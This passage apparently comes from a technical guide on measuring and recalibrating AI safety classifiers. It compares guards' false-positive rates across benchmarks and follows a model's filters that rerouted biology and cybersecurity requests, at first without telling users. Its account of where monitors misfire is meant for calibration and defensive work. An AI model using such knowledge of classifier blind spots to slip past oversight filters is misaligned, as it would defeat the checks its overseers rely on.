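The guards differ by only two of the 250 questions on XSTest, but results vary far more between test sets. Arbiter wrongly flagged 4.8% of the safe prompts in XSTest and 38.5% of those in Aegis. Another version of Arbiter, trained on Aegis data, wrongly flagged 13.5% of the safe Aegis prompts, though it missed more of the unsafe ones (14.0% compared with 7.8%). Much of the 38.5% therefore probably comes from Arbiter and Aegis defining "unsafe" differently. Someone who chose Arbiter for its 4.8% on XSTest could still block more than a third of the requests their own policy allows.

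#### Alarming words and harmful requests

Lek and colleagues found that false positives on NotInject, which contains only harmless sentences, increased with the number of words typical of attacks. Of the 113 sentences in each group, the guard Granite flagged 2 with one such word (1.77%), 6 with two (5.31%) and 12 with three (10.62%). No other guard flagged more than four sentences in any group, and ShieldGemma and the researchers' own guard flagged none.

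ShieldGemma's clean result is hard to reconcile with its many false positives on TRACE. The test sets differ, and the two teams may have turned the model's output into a verdict differently. Lek and colleagues flagged a text when the model gave it at least a 50% chance of being unsafe.

PHTest is a set of requests that only look harmful, such as how to kill a mosquito. The smaller Granite model wrongly flagged 72% of them, WildGuard 23% and Llama Guard 3 5%. Granite's false-positive rate of 10.62% on NotInject would have been a poor guide to its rate on PHTest.

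A harmful request can also lead a guard to flag a harmless reply. Lek and colleagues paired each of 250 safe replies once with a safe request and once with an unsafe one, then had the guards classify the reply. With the unsafe request, Qwen3Guard flagged the reply 42 percentage points more often and WildGuard 31 points more often. ShieldGemma and NemoGuard, which use a separate prompt for judging replies, flagged replies at nearly the same rate in both cases. A product that uses Qwen3Guard or WildGuard might therefore block its assistant's polite refusals.

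### Claude Fable 5: filters that reroute

In June 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with classifiers that could stop it from answering. They screened for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to train a competing model on Fable's answers. When a classifier flagged a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered it and the user received a notice. Anthropic acknowledged that it had tuned the classifiers cautiously and that they would sometimes catch harmless requests. It reported that they triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average.

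That figure counts correct flags as well as false ones, so it is not a false-positive rate. If nearly all sessions were harmless, though, at most about 5% of harmless sessions had a fallback to Opus. But an average over all users can hide a very high rate for some of them. Suppose 300 of 10,000 sessions are about biology and all of them fall back. Those sessions add only three percentage points to the overall rate, but a biologist would almost never get an answer from Fable.

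Something close to this happened at launch, when most biology and chemistry requests went to Opus. Outside evaluators also had trouble testing the model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable refused or rerouted some of their prompts, and that the fallback rate reached 100% on one benchmark, ProgramBench.

#### The case for a strict filter

Anthropic argues mainly that a miss could be catastrophic. In its tests, Fable outperformed experts on some complex biological tasks, and it could give someone developing a biological weapon help they couldn't find elsewhere. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the company knowingly launched with almost all biology queries blocked because the alternative was to delay the whole model by weeks or months. Falling back to Opus also inconveniences a user less than a refusal would.

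The break-even formula from the previous section shows how much this argument depends on the harm of a miss. Suppose that one biology request in 100,000 is dangerous, and that a strict filter flags an extra 50% of harmless requests to catch an extra 20% of dangerous ones. The strict filter is then worthwhile only if a miss is about 250,000 times as bad as a false positive. A ratio that high is plausible when a miss could help someone build a biological weapon and a false positive means an answer from a slightly weaker model, but not when a miss means a wrong late fee.

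False positives can also seriously hinder someone developing a drug, and Anthropic concedes that Fable isn't yet usable for professional biology research. Moving the threshold can't fully solve this, because a vaccine researcher and an attacker may send the same request. Knowing who is asking can help tell them apart, so Anthropic is opening the model to vetted researchers through trusted-access programmes.

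#### Hidden reroutes and later changes

At first, Anthropic could reroute users who were building their own AI models to a less capable model without telling them. After researchers objected, a spokesperson told Fortune (2026), "We made the wrong tradeoff," and warned that users might see more false positives while the company refined its classifiers. According to a follow-up by Fortune (2026), Anthropic then made these reroutes visible and had its developer interface return a reason for each flag. Before that change, a user could easily have mistaken a false positive for a poor answer from Fable and would not have known there was a flag to appeal.

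Anthropic later suspended access to Fable, and had redeployed it worldwide by early July. Anthropic reports that a new cybersecurity classifier blocks an attack technique that Amazon reported in over 99% of cases, but flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. According to *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026), the company also sorts cybersecurity requests into groups to decide whether to allow, monitor or block them, much like the ladder of powers above.

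In August, Anthropic narrowed the biology classifier. The company rewrote the rules that separate allowed from restricted content, consulted experts on them and retrained the classifier. Biology fallbacks fell by about 85% in Anthropic's tests, which mostly helped people with everyday health questions or schoolwork. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still fall back, now to Claude Opus 5.

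The 85% isn't a false-positive rate either, because fallbacks would also drop if the classifier missed more dangerous requests. Anthropic checked that the new version still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research, but published neither a false-positive rate nor a miss rate with the change.

### When to calibrate again

A judge's measured error rates apply only to the conditions under which the company measured them. These events call for a new calibration run:

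| Event | What can go wrong | What the company should do |
|---|---|---|
| A new judge model, prompt or threshold | Either error rate can change | Run all the fixtures, then a new trial without power to act |
| A new tool, or a new format for an old tool's output | The judge may not receive or recognise the evidence | Add fixtures that use the tool's real output |
| A new kind of traffic, such as business customers | The old rates may not apply | Review a random sample of the new messages and report their rates separately |
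| A new generator | It may make errors that the judge can't see, or write correct replies that the judge flags | Review samples of its replies, flagged and unflagged |
| A shift in the flag rate | The judge, the assistant or the customers' questions may have changed | Rerun the fixtures and sort a random sample of recent flags by cause |

Some variation in the flag rate is normal. In the trial, the judge raised an average of 130 flags a week. If flags occur independently, a week's total will rarely fall below about 96 or rise above about 164 by chance alone. These limits are three standard deviations either side of the average. In practice, flags tend to come in clusters, for example after a price change, so the company should compare this range with the totals from ordinary past weeks.

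The flag rate can stay steady even when the assistant and the judge have both changed. Suppose the assistant improves and its violations fall from 100 a week to 50, while the judge's false-positive rate rises from 1.0% to 2.2%. The judge still raises about 130 flags a week, but only 45 are correct, down from about 90. The company would notice the drop if staff kept reading a few random flags every week. It should also rerun the fixtures on a fixed schedule, because a provider can update the judge's model without much warning.

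The billing company should return the judge to logging or second checks until it has new measurements. A filter against grave harm may need to keep blocking in the meantime. Anthropic kept its broad biology classifier in place while it developed and tested the narrower one, accepting two more months of false positives.
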